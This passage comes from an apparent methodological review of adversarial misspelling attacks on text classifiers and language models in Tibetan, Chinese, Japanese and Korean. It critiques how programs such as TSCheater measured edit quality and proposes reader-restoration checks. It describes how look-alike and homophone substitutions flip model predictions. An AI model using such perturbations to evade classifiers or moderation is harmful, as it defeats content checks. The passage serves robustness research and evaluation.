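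r + w = 63.8 and r − w = 22.4

This gives r = 43.1 and w = 20.7. The attack made 58% of the correct answers wrong (43.1 of every 74.3) and corrected most of the wrong ones.

No readers checked these edits. Cao and colleagues judged quality by the number of changed syllables, which averaged fewer than two in titles of about 16 syllables. But one syllable can be half of a word, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

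In a later study, Cao, Gesang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that earlier Tibetan methods overestimated the quality of their edits. Their program, TSCheater, swaps syllables that look alike. They turned 18,833 syllables into images, compared the images and allowed replacements with a visual similarity above 0.8. They argue that syllables that look alike also have similar meanings, which is doubtful. The Tibetan words ང (*nga*, "I") and ད (*da*, "now") look similar but have unrelated meanings. TSCheater's edits are better understood as misspellings.

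This time, people did check the results. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, three annotators compared each edited text with its original, and all three had to give it at least 4 out of 5. The table shows how many texts passed:

| Program | News titles | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 89 | 78 |
| TSCheater, replacing syllables | 90 | 72 |
| TSCheater, replacing words | 136 | 79 |
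| TSTricker (uses masked language models), both versions | 30 | 19 |

TSCheater ran in two versions and produced the most accepted texts, but the version that replaces syllables did about as well as TSAttacker, the older program. It lowered accuracy on roughly 927 titles by 47 points, so it must have changed at least 437 predictions, and at most about 21% of those edits passed. An automatic limit on the number of changed letters ruled out some of the others before anyone read them.

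On the rating scale, annotators could also give the top score to an edit that was invisible or that left the meaning intact, so a look-alike edit could get that score on appearance alone. Because annotators could see the original, their ratings don't show whether someone with only the edited text could have recovered the original.

### Misspellings and more recent models

Yue, Shen and Lu (2026), in *Phun-Bench*, tested recovery directly by replacing the characters of well-known four-character idioms with others that sound the same and asking for the original. For example, 人杰地灵 became the meaningless 仁截帝聆. Three native speakers got nearly all of their sample right. GPT-4o got 61.8% right, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, got 97.7%.

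In separate steps, GPT-4o could write the pinyin for 99.6% of the altered idioms and name the idiom from the pinyin 94.6% of the time. It did much worse when it had to go straight from the altered characters to the original ones. Newer models that reason before answering may therefore have little trouble with this kind of edit. Idioms are also easier to restore than ordinary words, because each is a fixed phrase that the reader already knows.

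*Automatically Generating Chinese Homophone Words to Probe Machine Translation Estimation Systems*, a 2025 study of programs that score translations, replaced slang words with homophones that had done best in a human evaluation. Choosing replacements this way should reduce the number of unreadable edits.

Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* that same-sound errors had a limited effect on eleven small and medium-sized models. One such error turns 参加 ("participation") into 酸化 ("oxidation"), both pronounced *sanka*. Swapped or mistyped keys had a larger effect. The effect of same-sound errors may have been small partly because they came from a prepared list of words, and some pairs on it, such as 回答 ("reply") and 解答 ("solution"), are close in meaning.

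Korean combines letters into syllable blocks, and a typing error inside a block can produce another valid syllable. For example, dropping one consonant turns 감기 ("a cold") into 가기 ("going"). Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy on exam questions fell by up to 10 points when errors affected a quarter of the syllables. Correcting the text automatically first is risky because it can change the meaning. In one case, a correction program turned a garbled question about accounting information into a fluent question about information in general.

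### Judging a changed prediction after a misspelling

After a synonym swap, the tester asks whether the old label fits the new text. After a misspelling, the text as written may have no sensible label, so the tester should ask whether the old label fits the text that a reader would restore. The changed character doesn't have to preserve the meaning. For example, a reader who sees 部好 in place of 不好 ("not good") in a complaint will still understand "not good", even though 部 means "department".

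A better check is to show people only the edited text, ask them to write out what the author meant, and then have them label the text.

| What readers do | How to count a changed prediction |
|---|---|
| Restore the original | An error in handling misspellings, if the old label was correct |
| Read the edited text as a different, sensible text | An error only if the new prediction is wrong for that text |
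| Cannot tell what the author meant | Undecided |

The second row matters because some misspellings are real words that fit the sentence. The Chinese words for "rights" (权利) and "power" (权力) are both pronounced *quánlì*. If a program swaps them in an article about a president, readers may not suspect a mistake, even though the meaning has changed.

One of Liu and colleagues' news examples could belong in any of the three rows. The original text reports an Olympic champion's visit to 澳, a character that can stand for Macau or Australia. Its label is Hong Kong and Macau politics. The program replaced that character with one that sounds the same, and the prediction changed to sport. A reader who can still work out that the text means Macau can defend the old label, but otherwise sport is the obvious answer.

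The ability to read such spellings is useful in itself. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) describes how people writing Chinese reviews alter spellings to criticise a business without being detected. A sentiment model that misses the criticism has failed at its task, but this doesn't show how it handles synonyms. Testers should therefore report misspellings and synonym swaps separately, instead of combining them in one success rate as Liu and colleagues did with their 87.5%.
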